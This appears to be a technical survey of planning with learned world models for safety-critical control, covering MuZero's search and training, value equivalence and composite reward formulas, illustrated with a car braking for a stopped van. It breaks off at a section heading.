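# Planning with Learned World Models in Safety-Critical Control: Composite Rewards, Reliability and Verification

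## What a learned world model is and how a controller plans with it

A world model is a function that predicts what will happen next if a machine takes a given action. Older controllers use a known model, such as the rules of chess or a physics simulator that engineers wrote by hand. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings of past actions and their results. With either kind, the controller can test an action in the model before taking it in the world. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, traces the formal idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1990 and its arrival in mainstream deep learning to 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside its own learned model and then moved it to the real task. Developers now use such models for robots and cars.

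Control is safety-critical when a single mistake can cause serious, irreversible harm. A Go program that misjudges a position loses one game and can start another, but a car that misjudges a gap may kill someone, and no later decision can undo that. When a controller acts on a model's predictions, the model's errors can directly cause this kind of harm, so making good decisions on average is a poor guarantee of safety.

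### One task and the terms it needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second on a two-lane road. A van has stopped half across the lane ahead, and oncoming traffic leaves no room to pass. Ten times a second, the controller picks an action, which here is a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, the grip of the road and the van. The controller rarely has direct access to the state, so it must infer it from observations such as camera images. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) explains this for robots.

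After each step the designers' formula yields a number, the reward. Suppose it is +1 for every step in which the car holds its speed and its place in the lane, 0 while it brakes, and −100 for a collision, which ends the drive. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning from which most of these systems come, looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

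Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead affect the controller's choice. The designers choose γ, and although it is easy to mistake for a technical setting, in this example it determines whether the car stops. With firm braking the car needs about 62 metres to stop, so it must start braking 25 steps before it would reach the van. With γ = 0.8 the effective horizon is 5 steps, or half a second. At the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash, the collision penalty of 100 counts for less than half a point, while driving on earns nearly 5 points before the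 impact, so the car drives on. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps. The collision then counts for about 78 points against some 22 for driving on, so braking scores higher and the car stops.

Simulating long horizons takes a lot of computation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used γ = 0.997 for DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. That gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, but the agent simulates only 16 and relies on a second network's estimate of the final state's value to account for the rest. Most of the reward-based systems below use some version of this arrangement, so errors can come from either the simulated steps or the value estimate.

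### The planning loop

Once it has a model, the controller can plan in a loop. It observes the road, runs several candidate sequences of actions through the model, scores each predicted result, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and repeats. Control engineers call this model predictive control, and they used it with hand-written physics long before they used neural networks. For the van, the candidates might include braking now, braking in half a second and holding speed. The controller discards the rest of each plan so that every new observation can correct the last prediction.

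*V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper on a video model from Meta, describes an experiment in which this loop controls a robot arm. The goal is a photograph of the desired final scene. A network turns both the current camera image and the goal photograph into embeddings, which are arrays of numbers that summarise an image. In the timed test, the planner draws 800 candidate actions at random, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and scores each action by the distance between its predicted embedding and the goal's. It then draws a new batch around the best candidates and repeats this for ten rounds, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. The arm makes one move of at most about 13 centimetres, and the loop begins again.

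The researchers tested this in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per object in each. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Those rates are good for a tabletop demonstration but would be unacceptable for a car. Planning was also too slow for driving. Each decision took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, and the car in the example would travel 400 metres in that time. The same loop with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes per decision with a tenth as many candidates and failed every pick-and-place trial.

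The controller also plans only a short way ahead, because predictions get worse the longer the model runs on its own outputs and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the pick-and-place task, the researchers therefore supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

### Planning at the moment of decision, or training beforehand

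The robot arm plans when it has to choose an action. A model can also be used only beforehand, to train a policy. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the first approach decision-time planning and the second background planning. Decision-time planning computes one action for the current state, while background planning uses simulated experience to improve stored estimates, which the agent looks up when it has to act.

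DreamerV3 trains in its learned model, improving its policy on simulated sequences. In the real environment, it takes the action its policy network gives, with no lookahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans at decision time. Before each action, MuZero runs a tree search through its learned model, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

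A world model can be used to train a controller without being part of the deployed system. The 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, describe a simulator with 2 billion parameters that generates driving video. A small network learns to drive entirely inside that simulator by copying the actions the simulator proposes, and only the small network runs in the car. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) surveys driving policies derived from learned models in a similar way, and reports that they need less data but that their performance is sensitive to the model's accuracy and bias.

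It is not settled whether background planning or decision-time planning performs better. Alver and Precup found that background planning did better in simple versions that store every estimate in a table, while decision-time planning did as well or better in modern versions that use neural networks. MuZero complicates the comparison because it also uses its search results as training targets. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested variants of MuZero on eight tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100%. A variant that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to compute training targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. They concluded that planning helps most while the agent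 is learning. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without any search. A system described as planning with a learned model may therefore depend on that model very little once it is in use.

The choice between decision-time and background planning matters for safety because it determines how model errors affect the controller's actions. In decision-time planning, an error about the present situation makes the current action worse, but engineers can at least compare the prediction with what happened a moment later. A policy trained inside the model has already absorbed the model's errors, and the running system makes no prediction to compare. Hamrick and colleagues add that policies from background planning tend to be brittle in situations unlike their training. However, these policies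 respond immediately, which is a considerable advantage when a van is 62 metres away.

### Three kinds of learned model

Learned models differ in what they predict, and therefore in what anyone can check.

Models in the Dreamer line predict observations. The network compresses each image into a latent state, an internal vector that represents the situation, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. It is trained so that a decoder can rebuild the image from the latent state. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained the current member, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft, then improved its policy entirely inside the model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to mine diamonds in Minecraft without practice in the game itself, though it succeeded in only 0.7% of hour-long attempts.

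Because the output is video, people can test such a model by playing in it. A human player completed 14 of 16 set tasks inside Dreamer 4, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The player could also see errors, such as inventory items changing over time. The drawback is that the model has to use capacity on everything in the image, including details that matter little for driving, such as roadside hedges.

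MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and a policy, not images, and its latent state need not represent anything else. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because, from the same real starting situation, the total reward along a simulated path should match the total along the real one. This is efficient but somewhat worrying for safety. A value-equivalent model of the road can ignore a van's colour, but it can also ignore a stopped van if stopped vans never affected the reward in the training data. Recent work on this design includes *OptionZero* (2025), which adds planning with learned sequences of actions, and *TransZero* (2025), which uses a transformer network to expand the search tree in parallel.

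Models in the JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architecture) predict embeddings. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes a state encoder, an action encoder and a predictor. Training reduces the difference between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the actual next state. With that objective alone, the encoder could give every image the same vector and score perfectly, so developers prevent this collapse by adding another term to the objective or a slowly updated copy of the encoder. JEPA models have no decoder, so they produce no images to inspect, and the basic design has no reward. V-JEPA 2 is a JEPA model whose planner scores a plan only by how close its end comes to the goal photograph. If the arm knocks something over on the way, the score changes only if the final embedding reflects it.

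Two other models extend this design. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's encoder fixed and trains the predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations, whereas V-JEPA 2 used about 62 hours of video from one type of arm. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several such models, each working at a coarser time scale than the one below, to try to address the long-horizon problem. There is also some evidence that leaving out pixels has benefits beyond speed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a probing study in which training a video model to predict, rather than to rebuild images, made its latent states informative about actions. A probe shows only what information a network contains, so this is weaker evidence than a working robot would be.

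### Why learn a model, and what goes missing

An exact model is hard to beat where one exists. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searched using the known rules of Go, chess and shogi. Robotics and industrial control have no such exact rules, which is the reason Schrittwieser and colleagues give for learning the model. Practice on the real machine is a poor substitute because a half-trained policy on a robot is often unsafe, as the Dreamer 4 paper notes. Even where a simulator exists, it can be too slow to query thousands of times per decision.

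A hand-coded simulator can also be wrong. comma.ai's older one could simulate only small departures from the recorded speed, so policies trained in it did not reliably settle at a sensible speed on the highway. They also learned to exploit artefacts of the simulation. *openpilot 0.10* removed a hand-written model predictive controller, which needed careful tuning to be aggressive enough but not too aggressive. Known models should therefore not be trusted automatically, but their faults are in equations that someone can read and correct.

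A learned model offers no assurance away from its training data, whereas the rules of chess hold even in positions that nobody has played. A network predicts well, if at all, on inputs similar to its training examples. Inputs unlike those examples are out-of-distribution, and nothing in the training constrains the output for them. The V-JEPA 2 researchers capped the arm's moves at 13 centimetres because larger moves were comparatively rare in the recordings.

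How much this matters in practice varies with the task. In Go, search worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with the true rules, even with 10 seconds of search per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a larger gap in Cart Pole, a simple pole-balancing task, where search without the policy prior (the network's first guess at good actions) did far worse in the learned model than in the true one. A search for the highest score also finds plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them (model exploitation).

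Parmar proposes a measure for the gap, "representational risk". It is the average distance between the true and predicted probabilities of what comes next, taken over the situations and actions that the system meets in use, where 0 means the probabilities agree and 1 means they have nothing in common. The figure rises when the system meets states that were scarce in training. Because it is an average, a model that is badly wrong about one situation in ten thousand will still score close to zero. openpilot's simulator learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving, but a fleet records a lot of ordinary traffic and very few collisions, and nobody will stage collisions on a public road to collect more data.

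## How MuZero learns a model and searches it

AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise that a game had ended. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced these uses of the rules with a model that learns from records of the agent's own play, although MuZero still reads the list of legal moves for the real position. Deeper in the search it relies on its networks, which quickly learn to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in the records. That is harmless for illegal chess moves, but emergency braking may also hardly ever occur in a car's records, so the networks could learn to give it almost no probability too.

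### The three networks

The representation network, h, turns recent observations into a latent state. In Atari games it takes the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them, and outputs a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The latent state therefore has about 9,200 numbers, compared with nearly 900,000 in the images. The dynamics network, g, takes a latent state and an action and gives the next latent state and the reward for that step. The prediction network, f, takes a latent state and gives a policy and a value.

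s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, and k counts steps inside the model. MuZero runs h once per decision, on real observations. After that it calls only g and f, so planning ten steps deep means applying g ten times in a row with no new observation to correct the result.

### One search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree whose nodes are latent states and whose branches are actions. For each action a at each node s, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), an average value Q(s,a), the prior probability P(s,a) from f, and the reward and next latent state from g. Each simulation adds one node to the tree and has three stages.

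The first is selection. Starting at the root, which is the present situation, the search moves down the tree and at each node takes the action with the highest score:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · c · √n / (1 + N(s,a))

In this formula n is the number of visits to all actions at that node, and c = 1.25 + log((n + 19,653)/19,652). The logarithm hardly matters in a search of ordinary size, since after 800 simulations it has added only 0.04 to the 1.25. Researchers call the rule PUCT, for probabilistic upper confidence tree. Its first term favours actions that have turned out well in the model so far. Its second term is a bonus for actions to which f assigns a high probability and which the search has seldom tried.

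Selection ends when it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried at that node. The program then expands the tree by calling g once to get the new latent state and reward, calling f once to get a policy and value for that state, and adding the state as a new node with zero visits for each action. The amount of computation in a search is therefore easy to predict, since 50 simulations take about 50 calls to each network.

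Back-up carries the result up the path to the root. The program adds the discounted predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new node. Suppose the path in the van example was "hold speed, then brake", with predicted rewards of 1 and 0, and f gave the last latent state a value of −60 because a collision now looks likely. With γ = 0.99, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.98 × (−60), or about −58. The program computes the return from each action on the path onward, averages it into that action's Q and adds one to the action's visit count.

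Rewards differ in size from task to task, so before Q enters the score, MuZero rescales it to run from 0, the lowest value found so far anywhere in the tree, to 1, the highest. A huge penalty meant to rule out collisions can therefore shrink the differences between other plans. If gentle braking has the highest value in the tree, 30, firm braking has a value of 20, and the worst plan has a value of −100, the gap between the two ways of braking is 0.08 after rescaling. If a larger penalty lowers the worst plan's value to −10,000, the gap shrinks to 0.001, and the prior almost entirely determines which of the two the search explores.

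After the last simulation, MuZero picks a real action with probability proportional to N(root, a)^(1/T), where T is a temperature that the researchers lowered from 1 to 0.25 during Atari training. With visit counts of 6 and 4, T = 1 gives probabilities of 60% and 40%, and T = 0.25 gives 84% and 16%. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because a single mistaken prediction can give an action a high average after one visit, but the action gets many visits only if its value stays high as the search returns to it.

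### Ten simulations with two actions

Suppose the car can hold its speed or brake. The prior, learned from ordinary traffic, assigns 0.7 to holding and 0.3 to braking. For simplicity, assume every simulation that starts with holding returns 0.3 and every one that starts with braking returns 0.8, already on the 0 to 1 scale. Untried actions have a value of 0, and the search breaks the first tie by choosing the action with the higher prior.

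| Simulation | Score for holding | Score for braking | Action tried | Visits so far (hold, brake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | hold | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.38 | hold | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.53 | hold | 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.65 | hold | 4, 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | brake | 4, 1 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 1.22 | brake | 4, 2 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 1.11 | brake | 4, 3 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 1.05 | brake | 4, 4 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 1.01 | brake | 4, 5 |
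| 10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | brake | 4, 6 |

For the first four simulations, the prior determines the choice and the search selects holding. Each visit to holding lowers its bonus, while the bonus for braking rises with √n. At the fifth simulation the search tries braking and gets a much higher value, and from then on the value mostly determines the choice. After ten simulations, the prior's 70/30 preference for holding has become a 60/40 preference for braking. The search tries holding again at the fifteenth simulation.

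The result depends heavily on the prior. If f gives braking 0.05 instead of 0.3, the same arithmetic puts the first attempt at braking at simulation 55. MuZero used 50 simulations per decision in Atari, so with that budget it would hold its speed without ever trying braking in the search, even though its model predicts that braking is better. During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior at the root so that the search sometimes tries unlikely actions. A strong prior can also help, since *What model does MuZero learn?* contains evidence that it steers the search towards actions on which the model is more accurate.

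### The training loss

While it plays, MuZero stores each observation, action and reward, together with the visit proportions π and the root value ν that the search produced. For training, the program picks a stored step t, runs h on the observations up to that step, and then applies g five times (K = 5) using the actions that the agent really took. At each point along the way it compares the three predictions with targets:

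lₜ(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + λ‖θ‖²

θ stands for the weights of all three networks, and the last term keeps them small. The reward term compares the predicted reward rₜᵏ with uₜ₊ₖ, the reward that the environment really gave k steps later.

The value term compares the predicted value with a target z. In board games z is the final result. In Atari it is the sum of the next n = 10 real rewards and, for everything after them, the search's own estimate:

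zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The choice of n would matter for the van. The car must begin to brake 25 steps before the impact, but with n = 10 the target for that moment includes only the next ten real rewards, so a recorded collision falls outside them. The collision can affect the value there only through ν, after training has corrected the values of the later states. Its effect therefore spreads back ten steps at a time.

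The policy term compares the output of f with the visit proportions of the search. In the worked example, it would pull the prior from 70/30 towards 40/60, so the next search from a similar state would start closer to braking. Over millions of positions, this trains the policy network to play well without any search, but the network also learns the search's mistakes. Of the three targets, only the rewards come directly from the environment. The policy target comes wholly from a search inside the model, and the value target comes partly from one.

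MuZero trains h, g and f together. An error in the reward predicted at the fifth step is propagated back through all five applications of g and then through h, changing the weights of both. The latent state therefore comes to hold whatever helps predict rewards, values and search results a few steps later.

This loss does not train the latent state to match the world. After a real step of braking, there are two latent states for the same moment, one that g predicted and one that h computes from the new camera image. The loss never compares them. Schrittwieser and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. It is a drawback when rewards are rare. If play never reaches a reward, a model that always predicts zero fits the reward and value targets perfectly, whatever else it ignores. This may partly explain why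 MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards in which the human tester scored 4,753, though poor exploration would also explain it.

### Reanalyse

Stored search results become outdated as the networks improve. In a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, Schrittwieser and colleagues reran the search on stored play with the latest weights. They used the new visit counts as the policy target in 80% of updates and took a more up-to-date ν from a recent copy of the network. They also sampled each stored state about 20 times as often. With 200 million frames per game, this variant reached a median of 731% of human performance over 57 Atari games, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent trained on the same number of frames. The standard MuZero reached 2,041% but used 20 billion frames.

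Reanalyse can improve the training targets without running the machine again, which is useful when every hour of data is expensive. However, the rewards and observations are still the recorded ones, so if the records contain no hard braking, repeated searches only reproduce the model's assumptions about it.

### Value equivalence

Why should a model with no duty to resemble the world be any use for planning? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal answer. They start from the Bellman operator, the calculation that looks one step ahead. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, it returns

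𝒯π[v](s) = E[ r(s,A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is an action drawn from π and S′ is the state that follows. A model has its own version of this operator, which uses the model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if the two operators give the same result for every π in Π and every v in V.

The definition specifies how much a model may leave out. Every policy or function added to the sets rules out some models, and with all policies and all functions only a perfect model remains. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 degrees of freedom. With two independent policies, five independent functions leave at most 100 of them open, and ten leave none. Grimm and colleagues also proved that ordinary training, which fits the observed transitions as closely as possible, can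 miss a value-equivalent model that the network can represent.

A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) weakened the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent if, for every policy in Π, the value function computed in the model equals the true one. The model's transitions may then differ from the environment's even when Π contains all policies. The paper proves that if the values are right for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This is a strong guarantee, because a planner can rely on a model that is wrong in many details.

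In one of their experiments, they drew a properly value-equivalent model of a grid world with four connected rooms at random and followed the best policy in it. The simulated paths contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids, but the errors cancelled out and the values were the same. Such a model is fine for choosing actions by value, but its simulated paths are useless for checking whether the agent will avoid a certain square if the reward doesn't include that requirement.

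MuZero also falls well short of the condition in the theorem. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a smoothness assumption, a slightly simplified version of its loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence for only one policy, the agent's current one. The theorem requires equivalence for all deterministic policies, and there are already 1,024 of those with 10 states and 2 actions. If the agent always brakes early, the model is trained to be accurate about early braking, but planning also relies on its predictions for the alternatives. As a partial remedy, the researchers stored past versions of the policy and trained the model on the values of those policies as well, which slightly improved performance across the 57 Atari games.

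### Variants for control

The original MuZero lists every action at every node, which is possible with the 18 actions available in Atari games but not with a continuous action such as a steering angle. Sampled MuZero, introduced by Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), instead draws K actions at each node from the policy network and searches only those. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls tree search infeasible for continuous actions, but that is true only of a search that lists every action.

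Sampled MuZero draws likely actions more often, so also giving them a larger prior would count the policy's preference twice. To correct for this, it replaces the prior π in the PUCT formula with a quantity proportional to (β̂/β)·π, where β is the distribution from which it samples actions and β̂ is the share of samples that fell on each action. If β is the policy itself and all K samples are distinct, each sampled action gets a prior of 1/K. The policy then affects the search mainly by determining which actions are sampled. If the policy gives an emergency manoeuvre a probability of 5%, the manoeuvre is missing from 20 samples about 36% of the time, and the search then cannot choose it.

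In Go, searching 50 sampled moves out of 362 performed nearly as well as the full search. Sampled MuZero also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 action dimensions, using less than a tenth of the practice that earlier methods needed. Hubert and colleagues then tested it on a benchmark that adds problems found in real machines, such as delays and missing observations, to simulated bodies. The table gives Sampled MuZero's score, followed by that of the best of three other agents.

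| Difficulty | Cart and pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 861 / 734 | 960 / 512 | 987 / 866 | 289 / 103 |
| Medium | 517 / 399 | 449 / 94 | 946 / 466 | 109 / 1.3 |
| Hard | 245 / 138 | 71 / 63 | 348 / 352 | 1.2 / 1.4 |

Planning helped a great deal at the first two levels. At the hardest level, most of the advantage disappeared and the humanoid learned essentially nothing with any method.

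MuZero's model also leaves out chance, because the function g is deterministic and gives only one next state for each action. If the van ahead stays put nine times in ten and pulls back into the lane once in ten, a single predicted state has to represent both outcomes, and the search cannot prepare a different response to each. Stochastic MuZero, which Bista (2026) describes briefly in *Reinforcement Learning*, splits each step in two. The action leads to an "afterstate", the situation before chance has acted, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state, so the search tree can branch on chance outcomes as well as actions.

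For a controller with a tenth of a second per decision, simulations take up the most computing time. Gumbel MuZero, by Ivo Danihelka and colleagues, makes better use of a small number of them. It adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the prior, keeps the top few actions, and then repeatedly tests those that remain and drops the worse half. With 16 simulations and four candidates, each candidate gets two simulations, and the better two then get four more each. If the value estimates are reliable, the resulting policy improves on the prior even with few simulations. The method played Go well with as few as two or four simulations per move.

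EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, aims to reduce the amount of training data MuZero needs. It adds a loss term, absent from MuZero, that compares the latent state predicted by g with the one h computes from the real next observation. The agent learned Atari games from 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. The added term ties the model more closely to what happened, but h can still drop a detail from the latent state, in which case neither side of the comparison contains it.

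*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) built on these designs with ScaleZero, a single agent that learned 18 simulated control tasks together. ScaleZero's median score was higher than that of 18 agents of an earlier type, UniZero, each trained on one task.

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) identifies a flaw in the usual way of training on sampled actions. Most such agents represent the policy as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, σ, for each action dimension, and train it to make the search's winning action more probable. If the winner lies more than one σ from the mean, the update widens the curve as well as shifting it. Winners tend to lie far from the mean because, when value rises steadily in one direction, the best of ten samples is the one farthest in that direction, and its squared distance from the mean averages about 2.7σ². The policy therefore stays noisy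 when it should settle, and near the best action the expected loss grows with σ².

The proposed remedy divides each action dimension into bins and learns a probability for each bin, so the policy can assign all its probability to the action that the search chose. This introduces a rounding error, which finer bins reduce. To avoid listing every combination, the method samples bins separately in each dimension and combines them into K complete actions. It repeats the search several times at the same state, carrying the best action into the next search. The agent had the best overall scores on two suites of simulated control tasks, one of them for humanoid robots. Its actions also varied less from step to step, which would reduce wear on a real robot's motors.

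### What theory guarantees in linear systems

All these results are empirical. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that MuZero's way of learning a model works in one classical problem, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the control input, plus random noise. The controller sees only noisy linear measurements, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the input. Engineers can compute the best controller exactly if they know the system's matrices. Tian and colleagues assumed the matrices were unknown and learned the model from costs, without training it to reconstruct measurements.

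The algorithm first drives the system with random inputs for T steps. It then fits the cost summed over the next several steps as a quadratic function of recent measurements and inputs, which corresponds to MuZero's value prediction. Factoring the fitted matrix gives a map from that history to a latent state. A second fit, to the summed cost one step later, gives the latent dynamics, and standard equations then yield the controller. The bound on how far this controller's expected cost exceeds the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors.

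The proof also exposed a weakness in learning dynamics from costs alone. A cost such as the squared length of the latent state does not change if the state rotates, so the states (3, 4) and (5, 0) both cost 25. The two fits can therefore end up in different coordinate systems, in which case the predicted next state does not match the state that the representation computes at the next step. The algorithm fits an extra matrix to align the coordinate systems. MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, which is a reason not to cut K to 1 to save computation.

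Learning from a single cost figure per step also needs more data than learning from the measurements, especially in large systems. The guarantee also assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, so it doesn't cover cases like the stopped van, which never affected a reward. It further assumes that the system is stable without control, which rules out a balancing robot.

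## How several objectives are combined into one reward

MuZero's dynamics network predicts a single reward for each step, and the search adds up these rewards. A self-driving car must meet several objectives, such as reaching its destination, keeping away from other vehicles and giving its passengers a smooth ride. Before training starts, someone has to write a formula that combines these objectives into one number, called a composite reward. The formula determines which objectives the controller sacrifices when they conflict.

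Suppose the oncoming traffic has gone and the car can now pass the van. The designers score every plan from 0 to 1 on progress and on clearance, the room the car leaves beside the van. Plan A passes at full speed with little room to spare, and scores 1.0 on progress and 0.2 on clearance. Plan B, which most passengers would prefer, slows down and swings wide, and scores 0.7 on both.

### Weighted sums

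The simplest formula multiplies each score r by a weight w and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

With a weight of 0.7 on progress and 0.3 on clearance, plan A gets 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Plan B, which scores 0.7 on both objectives, gets 0.70, so the car squeezes past. Weighted sums typically fail in this way, when a good score on one objective offsets a terrible score on another. Here a clearance weight above 0.375 would reverse the choice, but a designer cannot tell that from the weights alone.

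Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement. A weight sets how much of one objective can be traded for another, but the requirement is usually a level, such as "at least half a metre". Finding the weight that produces that level takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one of their examples, at least 50% of a network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search took seven training runs to find a suitable weight. They also argue that everyone can see when a team loosens a stated limit, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

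Some good compromises cannot be reached with any choice of weights. Ramirez and colleagues show this by minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead, and no c gives this solution. For any c below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and for any c above 1 it is at x = 0, which is needlessly cautious. The same can happen in driving. Suppose a plan C, which waits behind the van, scores 0.2 on progress and 1.0 on clearance, and plan B scores only 0.55 on both. With equal weights A and C each get 0.6, and any other weights raise one of them further, so the car either squeezes past or waits, and never chooses B.

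*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if any single reward can express a goal stated over the long-run totals of several objectives, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. A designer who can find no weights that work may therefore have a goal that does not fit into one reward of this kind. Products and minimums fall outside the theorem because designers apply them at each step, before adding over time, which changes the goal. If a drive scores 1 and 0 on two objectives in its first step and 0 and 1 in its second, both objectives total 1, so the product of the totals is 1, but the sum of the step-by-step products is 0. Designers often want this for safety, so that a long stretch of careful driving does not offset a moment of recklessness.

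### Products and gates

A product multiplies the scores:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Plan A now gets 0.20 and plan B gets 0.49, so the car swings wide. Engineers use the term "gate" for a factor that can only be 0 or 1, because a 0 makes the whole reward 0 regardless of the other factors.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used a product to train a driving policy by trial and error in the CARLA driving simulator, without a learned model:

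rₜ = RCₜ × Πpₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. Each factor pₜ is 1 while the car follows a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while it breaks that rule. A collision subtracts T = 1 from the reward and ends the episode, so the car receives no further reward.

They compared this product reward with a popular one that adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. Increasing the training batch from 256 to 1,024 samples cut the additive reward's driving score, a benchmark figure that falls with every infraction, from 34 to 2, while the product reward's score rose from 21 to 38. With the large batches, the policy trained on the additive reward learned not to drive on many routes, because a stationary car still earned high rewards for position and orientation. Some policies trained on the additive reward also learned to wait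 at green lights, because it rewarded a car for standing still at a red light and the next red light in CARLA comes soon. Under the product reward, a stationary car earns nothing and a whole route is worth at most 100 points, so a policy can't keep collecting reward indefinitely.

Multiplying the objectives together can leave the policy with no signal to learn from. Early in training the policy scores poorly on every objective, and if any factor is 0, improving the others doesn't change the reward. Jaeger and colleagues therefore kept factors such as comfort above 0, because an untrained policy cannot avoid violating them. Small factors also weaken the signal. If progress and clearance are both at 0.05, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to their product. The product did worse than the additive reward at the smaller batch size, probably because its signal is so weak.

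### Smooth minimums

A designer may want the reward to follow the worst objective. The plain minimum does that, but it changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst, and improving any of the others earns nothing. A smooth minimum softens this by taking a weighted average in which the weights depend on the scores themselves:

R = Σₖ wₖrₖ, where wₖ = exp(βrₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

At β = 0, the combined reward is the ordinary average, and as β becomes more negative it approaches the minimum. With β = −5, clearance gets 98% of the weight in plan A. Plan A's reward is then 0.21, and plan B's is 0.70.

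With this formula, improving a score lowers the reward if that score is already more than 1/|β| (0.2 here) above the combined reward. Raising a score also reduces its weight in the average, and beyond this point the lost weight outweighs the gain. Suppose the clearance score is stuck at 0.2 because the road is narrow. The reward is 0.214 with progress at 1.0 and 0.255 with progress at 0.5, so the car gets a higher reward for going slower even though the clearance is no better. A logarithmic version, (1/β) log of the mean of exp(βrₖ), avoids this problem because it rises whenever any score rises.

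### Limits kept apart from the reward

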